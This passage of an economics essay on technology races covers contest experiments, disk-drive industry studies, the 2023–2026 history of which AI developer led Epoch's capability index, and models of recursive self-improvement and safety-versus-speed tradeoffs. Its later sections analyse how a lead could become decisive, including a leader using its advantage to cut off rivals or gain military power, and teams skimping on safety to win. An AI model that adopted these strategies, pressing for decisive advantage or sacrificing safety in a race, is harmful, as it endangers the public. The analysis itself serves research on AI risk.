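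If firms respond in the same way, a breakthrough could discourage a rival even where Harris and Vickers's effect is weak, because the rival would conclude that it faces a stronger competitor. Harris and Vickers leave this out of their model by assuming that firms already know each other's abilities.

### Why people overspend when they are behind

Players overspent throughout Mago and colleagues' experiment, not only when they were behind. In the simplest version, each player spent an average of 60.8 francs per contest instead of the predicted 32.0, so two players together spent about 122 francs competing for a prize of 100.

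Inexperience explains some of this. Spending fell over the 20 contests but remained well above the prediction in the last five. Random mistakes probably also raise followers' average spending, because when the best choice is to spend nothing, every mistake means spending too much. But mistakes alone do not easily explain why 61% of Kassab and Xie's followers ran fast when two points behind, since in quantal response models of such mistakes, the most profitable option is also the most common. Either leaders made enough mistakes to make a chase worthwhile, or followers wanted something besides money.

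They may simply have liked winning. Mago and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sheremeta in which about half the participants spent money to win a contest with a prize of zero. Pleasure in winning each round could explain the followers' behaviour, but pleasure in winning the whole contest would not, because it would raise everyone's spending in proportion and the leader would still spend three times as much as the follower. The table shows the theory's predictions for the simplest version if winning a round is worth an extra 50 francs to a player.

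| | Standard prediction | Prediction with pleasure worth 50 a round | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, each player | 16.4 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Second round, leader | 14.1 | 27.7 | 28.5 |
| Second round, follower | 4.7 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| Third round, each player | 25.0 | 37.5 | about 32 |

This assumption fits the results much better than the standard prediction does, especially for the follower. But it fails in the version where luck matters more. There it implies that the follower should spend nearly 40% more than the leader in the second round, whereas the two spent about the same.

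Some players may have wanted to out-earn their rival rather than maximize their own earnings. In a single-round contest for a prize of 100, this would raise each player's spending from 25 to 50. Others may have overestimated small chances of winning, as people often do in studies of gambling choices. That would affect followers most, since their chances are the smallest.

Mago and colleagues also tested whether players were reluctant to abandon money they had already spent. Players who had spent more in the first two rounds also spent more in the third. However, average spending varied from player to player, from 11 to 128 francs per contest in the simplest version. If some players always spend more than others, the same correlation would appear even if nobody cared about past spending.

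People don't overspend in every contest. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) confirmed that people overbid in all-pay auctions, but found that they underbid in *wars of attrition*, where both sides keep paying until one gives up. Fudenberg and colleagues' first model resembles a war of attrition because each firm pays a fixed yearly cost and can only stay or quit. The behavior of stubborn followers in other experiments may therefore not predict well how followers would act in that race.

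### Disk drives and mainframe computers

An experimenter chooses the prize, the number of steps in the race and what counts as progress. Experiments can therefore show how people respond to a lead, but economists have to study industries to learn which model's rules resemble real research.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied innovation by makers of computer disk drives, an industry he considered especially suitable for identifying racing. He found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern remained after he controlled for technological opportunity, limited access to finance, and firms' entry and exit. He considered it consistent with Reinganum's work, in which incumbents invest less than challengers.

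A pattern like this could arise without rivalry. Suppose two manufacturers each introduce a new drive every two years, one in odd years and the other in even years, and every new drive is the best so far. The follower is then always the next to innovate, although neither firm is responding to the other. Lerner's results contain some evidence against this explanation. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants, two situations in which he expected firms to respond less to particular rivals. A fixed product cycle would not obviously produce that difference.

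Khanna (1995) also studied new products, in mainframe computing. Doraszelski cites studies by Khanna, Lerner, Grabowski and Baxter (1973), and Scherer (1992) as evidence that followers at least sometimes try to catch up, which he regards as closer to action-reaction than to increasing dominance.

The disk drive industry also provides evidence for lasting leads. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model against industry data from 1977 to 1997, and the data supported it. In the model, small firms sell their own innovations when they pioneer a new generation of drives or improve a young one. In mature generations, they license their innovations to others, and the existing leaders stay ahead.

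This need not contradict Lerner. A new generation may let a small firm enter at the frontier, as in Vickers's auction, while a mature one gives established firms an advantage that is harder to overcome. Patent studies support a similar distinction. *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) reports that Cefis (2003) found innovators were more likely to keep innovating in sectors where new knowledge builds on old and firms learn by doing.

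These studies measure results more directly than effort. A firm may introduce a new disk drive because it spent more, because it was lucky or because it found the leader's design easy to copy. Company accounts usually show a firm's total research budget, not what it spent on one race. Lerner's finding is therefore good evidence that followers often make the next innovation, but weaker evidence for Doraszelski's prediction that they work harder.

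### Followers that leave no record

Epsilon-preemption is particularly hard to observe in an industry. If a follower quits at once, it introduces no product and may never file a patent. A study of active competitors will therefore miss that follower and mostly cover races in which the lead did not settle the outcome. The followers that remain probably have lower costs, better ideas or more to gain than those that quit.

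Kassab and Xie's experiment shows how misleading this can be, because they recorded the players who did nothing as well as those who invested. The next table gives average effort on the scale from 0 to 2, calculated from their figures, first for all players and then only for those who invested in that round.

| Gap in points | Followers, everyone | Leaders, everyone | Followers who invested | Leaders who invested |
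|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

Across all players, leaders worked harder than followers at every gap, and almost twice as hard at a gap of four points. But among only the players who invested, followers worked harder at every gap. Someone who saw only those players would therefore report action-reaction, the opposite of the pattern across all players.

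The same problem could affect studies of real industries, although nobody can tell by how much from product records alone. Lerner's control for turnover helps with firms that entered the industry and later left, but it cannot account for a firm that considered making a better drive, saw that a rival was ahead and never started. An industry with one unchallenged leader is also hard to interpret, because rivals may have given up or no other firm may ever have been able to compete.

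To tell these cases apart, researchers would need dated records of the projects firms considered, started and abandoned, including those that produced nothing. They could then check whether firms tended to stop soon after learning that a rival was ahead. They would still need to interpret the records carefully, because a rival's success and a firm's decision to quit can share a cause, such as news that the technology will be worth less than expected.

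## How leads among frontier AI developers have behaved

Progress is easier to date among AI developers than in most industries because they release new models every few months and outsiders run those models on the same tests. On the broadest public measure, the lead passed between firms nine times from February 2024 to June 2026, and OpenAI gained or lost it each time. Followers overtake leaders in this industry, but many of the leads were small, and the lead can alternate even between equal firms if they release models at different times.

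### One scale for many tests

The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines scores from more than 50 *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and each model has a capability C. The model's expected score on the benchmark follows a logistic curve:

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

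Epoch estimates all these numbers together from models' scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3. Models with capabilities of 147, 150 and 153 should then score 29%, 50% and 71%, respectively. If the difficulty were 120, all three would score more than 99.9%, and the benchmark could not separate them.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, placing Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

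Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores in its index together, adding a benchmark can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested, and this can change which model leads. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks feed into the index. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the data behind a July analysis by Epoch AI, Fable 5 was second, with 161.00 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, it was first again, by 162.48 to 161.71. Each of these scores has a 90% interval of about three points either way, so the two models are practically level.

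### Seventeen records, nine changes of firm

In its July analysis, Epoch AI counted 17 models that had led since OpenAI's GPT-4, holding the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but a firm that beats its own record keeps the lead. The September data also contain 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. Eight of them were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models, and the other nine moved the lead to a different firm.

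| Leading firm | Model that took the lead | Date | Margin in points | Length of the firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 1.1 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 | 200 days |
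| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 2.0 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | At least 84 days |

(Epoch's July analysis dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier, which would give Google's first lead 22 days.)

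OpenAI held the lead for 81% of the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. The median completed lead lasted twelve weeks, compared with seven weeks for a single model.

The table ends on 1 September 2026 with Anthropic in the lead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, and Epoch scored it at 167, which ended Anthropic's lead after 86 days. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Globaia uses later Epoch data and reports a top score of 174 and 12 changes of lead between labs. The lead may have changed twice more after Astra, or Epoch's re-estimates may have reordered some older models. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September data.

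Firms that regained the lead took between 16 days and 21 months to do so. OpenAI regained it five times, after 40, 84, 16, 23 and 86 days. Google took seven months to regain it after its first loss, and had still not regained it nearly nine months after its second. Anthropic regained it after 72 days in 2024, but took 21 months the next time.

Parts of this history could be wrong because of measurement error. Only o1-mini beat the previous leader by enough that their likely ranges did not overlap. Models with overlapping ranges are not necessarily equal, but their order is less certain. If Claude 3 Opus was really slightly worse than GPT-4, OpenAI led continuously from March 2023 to June 2024. If Fable 5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic never led in the summer of 2026.

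### Turning points into time

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A 3-point gap therefore represented about four and a half months of progress at the old rate and about ten weeks at the new one. Using the September data, Epoch fitted a line to only the record-setting models since September 2024 and got 14 points a year. At that rate, a 3-point gain takes eleven weeks.

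Converting a score gap into time can exaggerate how far a follower has fallen behind. Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's best model, GPT-5 Pro, by 2.8 points, which is ten weeks of progress at 14 points a year, but OpenAI retook the lead in 23 days. GPT-5 Pro was already six weeks old when Gemini 3 Pro appeared, and OpenAI had presumably kept working. If OpenAI progressed at the usual rate during those six weeks, it would have gained 1.6 points, leaving Google ahead by 1.2 points, or about a month.

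### Why equal developers would take turns in the lead

Staggered releases alone can make the lead alternate, as in the earlier example of two disk drive makers. Suppose two equally good AI developers, A and B, each improve steadily by 14 points a year. A releases its best model every January and July, and B every April and October. Each release then takes the lead by 3.5 points, or three months of progress.

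The lead in released models can alternate even if one developer is always ahead in research. The next table shows how far each new model beats the rival's latest one, first if the developers are equal and then if A's research is always one month ahead.

| Month | Who releases a model | Margin if A and B are equal | Margin if A is always a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 3.5 | 4.7 |
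| April | B | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| July | A | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| October | B | 3.5 | 2.3 |

B keeps taking the lead unless A's true advantage reaches three months. An alternating lead can therefore occur with real leapfrogging, with equal developers, or with one developer staying slightly ahead throughout. Someone who saw only the releases might describe all three as action-reaction.

Release frequency also affects how much of the time a developer leads. Suppose developers A and B are equally capable, but A releases a model every two months and B every six. B would lead for one month after each of its releases and A for the next five, so A would lead 83% of the time. OpenAI released record-setting models far more often than its rivals, so its lead during 81% of the period is weak evidence of superior research.

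The models that failed to take the lead are more informative. If two developers were equal and improved steadily, each model that beat its developer's previous best would also set an overall record on release. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic released nine models that beat its own previous best but did not set an overall record. They came out between six weeks and five and a half months after another developer first reached the same score, with a median delay of ten weeks. Anthropic was therefore probably behind for most of that period, and release timing cannot explain all of OpenAI's advantage.

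Fable 5 could still be a case of leapfrogging. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, was about twelve weeks late when it appeared on 28 May 2026, and Fable 5 took the lead less than two weeks later. But Anthropic must have been developing Fable 5 before it released Opus 4.8, so the sudden change only shows when Anthropic's progress became public.

### Whether larger jumps brought longer leads

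In the two-stage models, a breakthrough can put one firm so far ahead that the other quits. The nearest equivalent in AI is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, including o1-mini, which beat the old record by 6.6 points. Its successor, o1, added another 6.0 in December. Epoch's fitted trend for earlier kinds of model was 6 points a year, so each jump equaled at least a year of progress at that rate.

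Rivals caught up much sooner than that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek passed o1-mini after 130 days with its R1 model, and Google passed o1 after 104. Anthropic had come within a point of o1 after 69 days. They could all build reasoning models themselves instead of following the old, slow path to the same score. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, its rivals also had more reason to try it, as in Choi's model of a breakthrough that encourages followers.

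The table below groups 16 record-setting models by how much they improved on the previous record. It shows how long a rival firm took to match each model's score, even if the original firm had released a better model by then. It leaves out GPT-4, which has no earlier record to compare with, and Fable 5, which no rival had matched when the data ended.

| Improvement on the previous record | Models | Median time until a rival matched it | Range |
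|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 points | 7 | 72 days | 38 to 161 days |
| 1.5 to 3.5 points | 7 | 96 days | 16 to 216 days |
| More than 6 points | 2 | 117 days | 104 to 130 days |

Rivals took longer to match larger jumps, but the relationship is loose, and two large jumps are too few to establish a rule. Which firm made the jump seems to have mattered more than its size. When Google improved the record by 2.0 and 2.8 points, OpenAI matched it in 16 and 23 days. When OpenAI made jumps of a similar size, its rivals needed between 47 and 216 days. One would expect this difference if OpenAI usually had further progress waiting to be released and its rivals usually did not.

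How long a lead lasts also depends on how fast the whole field is moving. During 2023, the best rival to GPT-4 in Epoch's data was about 5 points behind it, and rivals took almost a year to catch up. After reasoning models arrived, rivals closed slightly larger gaps in three or four months. A breakthrough that speeds up everyone's progress can therefore shorten the lead it creates.

The jumps on individual tests in 2026 were larger. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI agents learn to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. The foundation recorded 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9% that day using context-management features designed by OpenAI, but the lower figure is the like-for-like comparison. Opus 5 had "easily" topped the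 test, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but lost the lead after 41 days.

Opus 5 scored 161.59 on Epoch's index, below Fable 5, so it did not set a record. Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show a similar contrast. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier, while Fable 5 reached 88% and beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Yet on Epoch's index, Fable 5 was only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version of OpenAI's model. A developer may advance suddenly on one kind of task without getting far ahead in general.

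### The followers further back

On 1 September 2026, eight developers had a model within about 7 points of the best one. The last column converts each gap into time at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Points behind | Approximate time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 4.6 months |
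| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5.2 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |

Google's position partly reflects what it chose to release. Flash is its line of smaller, faster models, and it had not released a new model in its larger Pro line since February.

Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese. Every record-setting model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Kimi K3's lag was therefore close to the shortest in that range.

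Some followers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). In Epoch's 2025 comparisons, even a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

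The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. But the best score rose unusually fast between October 2025 and April 2026, at about 21 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take four and a half months. The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks.

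These followers have kept releasing models despite being several months behind, whereas under epsilon-preemption they would have dropped out. But the premises of that result do not fit this industry well. A developer that comes second can still sell its model and compete to build the next one, so a small lead does not necessarily make the race unprofitable for everyone else.

A more distant follower may still give up. MosaicML, Stability AI, Baichuan, Salesforce and the Technology Innovation Institute all have models from 2023 in Epoch's September table. Those models were all at least 9 points behind GPT-4, or a year and a half of progress at the rate of the time. The table includes no models from these five developers after May 2024. Some may have left the race because they were too far behind, as Lippman and McCardle's model would predict. Others may have specialised, or released models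 that Epoch did not score because they had results on fewer than four benchmarks.

### What public releases leave out

Developers can use their models before release, so a release date shows only when customers gained access. Epoch's July table gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date. OpenAI therefore announced o3 more than three months before Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 days, Google had the best model available to customers, but it may never have been ahead in research.

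Anthropic's record has a similar gap. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, only to selected users. Anthropic called Mythos 5 an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview and claimed it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Outsiders could not check this claim. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* noted that they could not independently evaluate a model Anthropic had not released publicly. An early version of Mythos Preview appears in Epoch's July table without a score. If that version was better than OpenAI's models of the time, Anthropic's lead began before June, and OpenAI's lead was shorter than the apparent 180 days.

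Even public models can be hard to score. Fable 5 passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. In one set of tests, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks, and it counted the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. That score reflects what customers receive, but it may understate what Anthropic's best model can do.

Which developer is ahead can also depend on the index. In July 2026, Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's index but was behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two were level at 53 points. Astra scored 6 points higher than OpenAI's previous model, a large gain that was only enough for a tie.

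## Whether a lead in AI could become decisive

A lead in AI could become decisive in two ways. The follower might quit because it no longer expects to gain by continuing, as in epsilon-preemption. Or the leader's advantage might grow so fast that the follower could not catch up even if it kept trying. The strongest developers have so far kept taking the lead from each other, but the conditions that determine whether either outcome occurs could change.

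### Why small leads have not driven rivals out

AI developers that come second can still sell their models, unlike the losers in Fudenberg and colleagues' first model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have both grown quickly while the lead passed between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic an outlier.

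The prize in AI could become harder to share. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It measures the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. The advantage is larger if the winner can quickly turn the technology into military power. The winner's advantage in selling chatbots and coding tools is far below 1, but the same companies may also be in a race where it is much closer to 1.

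Sharing the prize does not by itself make a race profitable for two developers. In the earlier natural-monopoly race, two level firms each expect to lose 10, whether the winner keeps the whole prize of 100 or they split it. But the runner-up's product could bring in extra money from customers whom the winner's product does not suit. If this extra money exceeds 20, two level firms can both expect a profit. If it exceeds about 22, a follower one month behind will stay in even if the leader never quits.

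It is hard to tell whether the AI race passes this test. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. The survival of several developers therefore shows that investors expect more than one to succeed, which is weaker evidence than profits would be.

A follower also needs a way to pass the leader, which the first model rules out. A frontier AI model's capability depends largely on computing power, or *compute*, and on *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. They also estimate that multiplying compute by 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points on Epoch's index.

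On these figures, a developer with the leader's algorithms but a third of its compute would trail by roughly 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, which is six months of progress at 14 points a year. A developer with as much compute as the leader but year-old algorithms would trail by the same amount. The first could catch up by buying chips and the second by learning newer methods, without repeating the leader's research year by year.

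Followers can learn a leader's methods from published papers or from researchers who change employers, and they can train a model on the outputs of the leader's model. But copying mainly helps a follower catch up. For example, a developer can't train on a rival's outputs until it can use the rival's model, and by then the rival has probably started on the next one. To get ahead, a follower needs something the leader lacks, such as a new method or more compute.

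Developers also see little of each other's unreleased work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute developers use to run AI systems for their own research, and little on the compute used to train models since 2024. Epsilon-preemption requires rivals to follow each other's progress from day to day. Developers may know more about their rivals than the public does, but probably not enough to do this.

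In the information-lag model, a follower quits if it trails by more than the work a firm does at the normal pace during one lag. If developers learned about each other only from releases three months apart, this threshold would be about 3.5 points. Google, xAI and Meta were all further behind than that on 1 September 2026 and were still releasing models, so secrecy alone does not explain why they stayed in the race.

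In the first model, stopping is also final. AI developers paused some training in 2026, but a developer that pauses can keep its models, staff and chips. If it made no progress for a month while its rivals continued to gain 14 points a year, it would lose about 1.2 points relative to them. OpenAI has recovered from larger deficits. If progress were accelerating, a month's pause would put the developer further behind.

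### How a constant head start could become a growing gap

A lead could also become decisive even if the follower does not quit. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, the developer with the best system may improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes a version of this argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that, since AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

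A small model shows when this would happen. Let A be a developer's level of technology, and suppose that it rises at the rate

dA/dt = kA^p.

The exponent p sets how strongly the present level speeds up further progress. Two developers follow this formula, but the leader started six months earlier. With k set to 1, a developer at level 1 improves at a rate of 100% a year. Time is measured from when the follower reaches level 1. The table shows the leader's level as a multiple of the follower's.

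| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 1.44 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 1 year | 1.36 | 1.65 | 4.00 |
| 15 months | 1.33 | 1.65 | 9.00 |

The condition for divergence is that p is greater than 1. Below that, the multiple shrinks towards 1, and at exactly 1 it never changes. (When p is 1.5, the formula gives the leader an infinite level after 18 months, so it must break down before then.)

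In every column, though, the follower stays exactly six months behind. When p is 1.5, the leader reaches level 64 after 15 months and the follower after 21. A growing technology gap is therefore not enough to decide the race. The leader also has to use its advantage to stop the follower within those six months, perhaps by taking its customers, buying the chips the follower needs or gaining military power over its government. Faster growth makes this easier because the leader can do more with a six-month head start.

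Copying makes divergence less likely. Measure the gap by the natural logarithm of the multiple, and suppose that copying alone would close it at a rate of m a year. If both developers are improving at a rate of g a year, a small gap grows only if

(p − 1)g > m.

When p is 1.5 and growth is 100% a year, copying keeps the gap from growing if the copying rate m is more than 0.5, a rate that would remove about 39% of a gap in a year. By level 4, growth has reached 200% a year, and m has to be more than 1. As progress speeds up, a follower that relies on copying must therefore copy faster, and a leader gains more from secrecy.

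Revenue can also widen a gap, because a better model brings in more money, which pays for more compute, which improves the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such effects already operate within individual AI firms. But investors provide most of the money, so a follower can keep up with the leader's spending for as long as it keeps their confidence.

### Whether AI research has reached that point

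Cunningham and colleagues worked out what the condition p > 1 means for AI research. They call the result *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and compute stop growing. It requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, or how much faster algorithmic efficiency grows than research effort. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
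- **The gain in research effort** from one more point on Epoch's index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
- **The gain in capability** from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

The second number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

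To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies from that time did not show conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its own engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Claude would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

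On these figures p is less than 1, so a lead in algorithms would tend to shrink if neither developer added compute or staff. The true value of p may be even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. People are also only one part of research, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If AI sped up only that third of the work, 9% a point would become about 3%.

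The recent gain could also be higher than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

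Neither measure shows how much faster research is going. Some of the extra code may be of little use, and even a well-chosen experiment needs compute. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is "not inevitable".

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI had become much more useful in research. But it also means research effort was growing faster than before, so unless algorithms improved faster too, the return to research fell.

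Better algorithms may also help little without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose two developers both have a T of 10, while the leader's A is 40 and the follower's is 12. Both have a capability of 100, because neither has enough compute to make full use of its algorithms. The leader's research puts it ahead only if it also gets more compute. Real algorithms are probably less limited by compute, but evidence suggests that recent ones help most when developers use a lot of it.

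A gap could also widen for a while and then close. AI might mainly speed up one part of the work, such as making programs run efficiently on chips. If those programs already run at half the maximum possible speed, the leader can at most double their speed, and the follower will eventually reach the same limit. The gap might also be limited to work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. That would still matter in a race where such work counts most. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power.

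### How the size of a lead affects caution

A lead also affects how much risk developers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

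If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would try to beat it. With the same e, the leader could be completely safe if its lead were 0.5, but would take almost no precautions if its lead were close to zero.

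In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found another reason for a firm with a large lead to be more careful. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops keeps selling the technology it has. The chance of a disaster that ends all profits depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone.

A firm that is the only one still advancing should stop when the hazard rate of disaster exceeds the rate at which further progress raises its profits. In one example, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 plus the rival's market share, and the hazard rate at level x is 0.2e^(0.4x). If the rival has already stopped, the leader's choice depends on the size of its lead.

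| Leader's lead when it stops | Rival's market share | Level at which the leader stops | Hazard rate at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 27% | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| 1.9 | 13% | 1.9 | 0.43 |

A leader that is further ahead has fewer customers left to win, so it has less reason to take further risks.

Both models concern the leader's caution, but a follower may also be able to cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is not too far behind, it cuts corners on safety to try to win, and the danger falls if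 it catches up.

A bitter rival may therefore be more dangerous when it is moderately behind than when it is level or far behind. This fits the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where fear of falling behind was one source of unsafe choices. A leader might try to reassure such a rival by sharing some of its discoveries in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

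### What rivals know, and what a third developer changes

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams become less safe as they learn more about capabilities, including their own. If e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
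| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 53% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether a race is close. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models how public information about states' capabilities affects safety in a race. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so even the smallest lead is decisive.

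Knowing whether a rival is still advancing can also matter more than knowing how capable it is. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh began their paper with this exchange.

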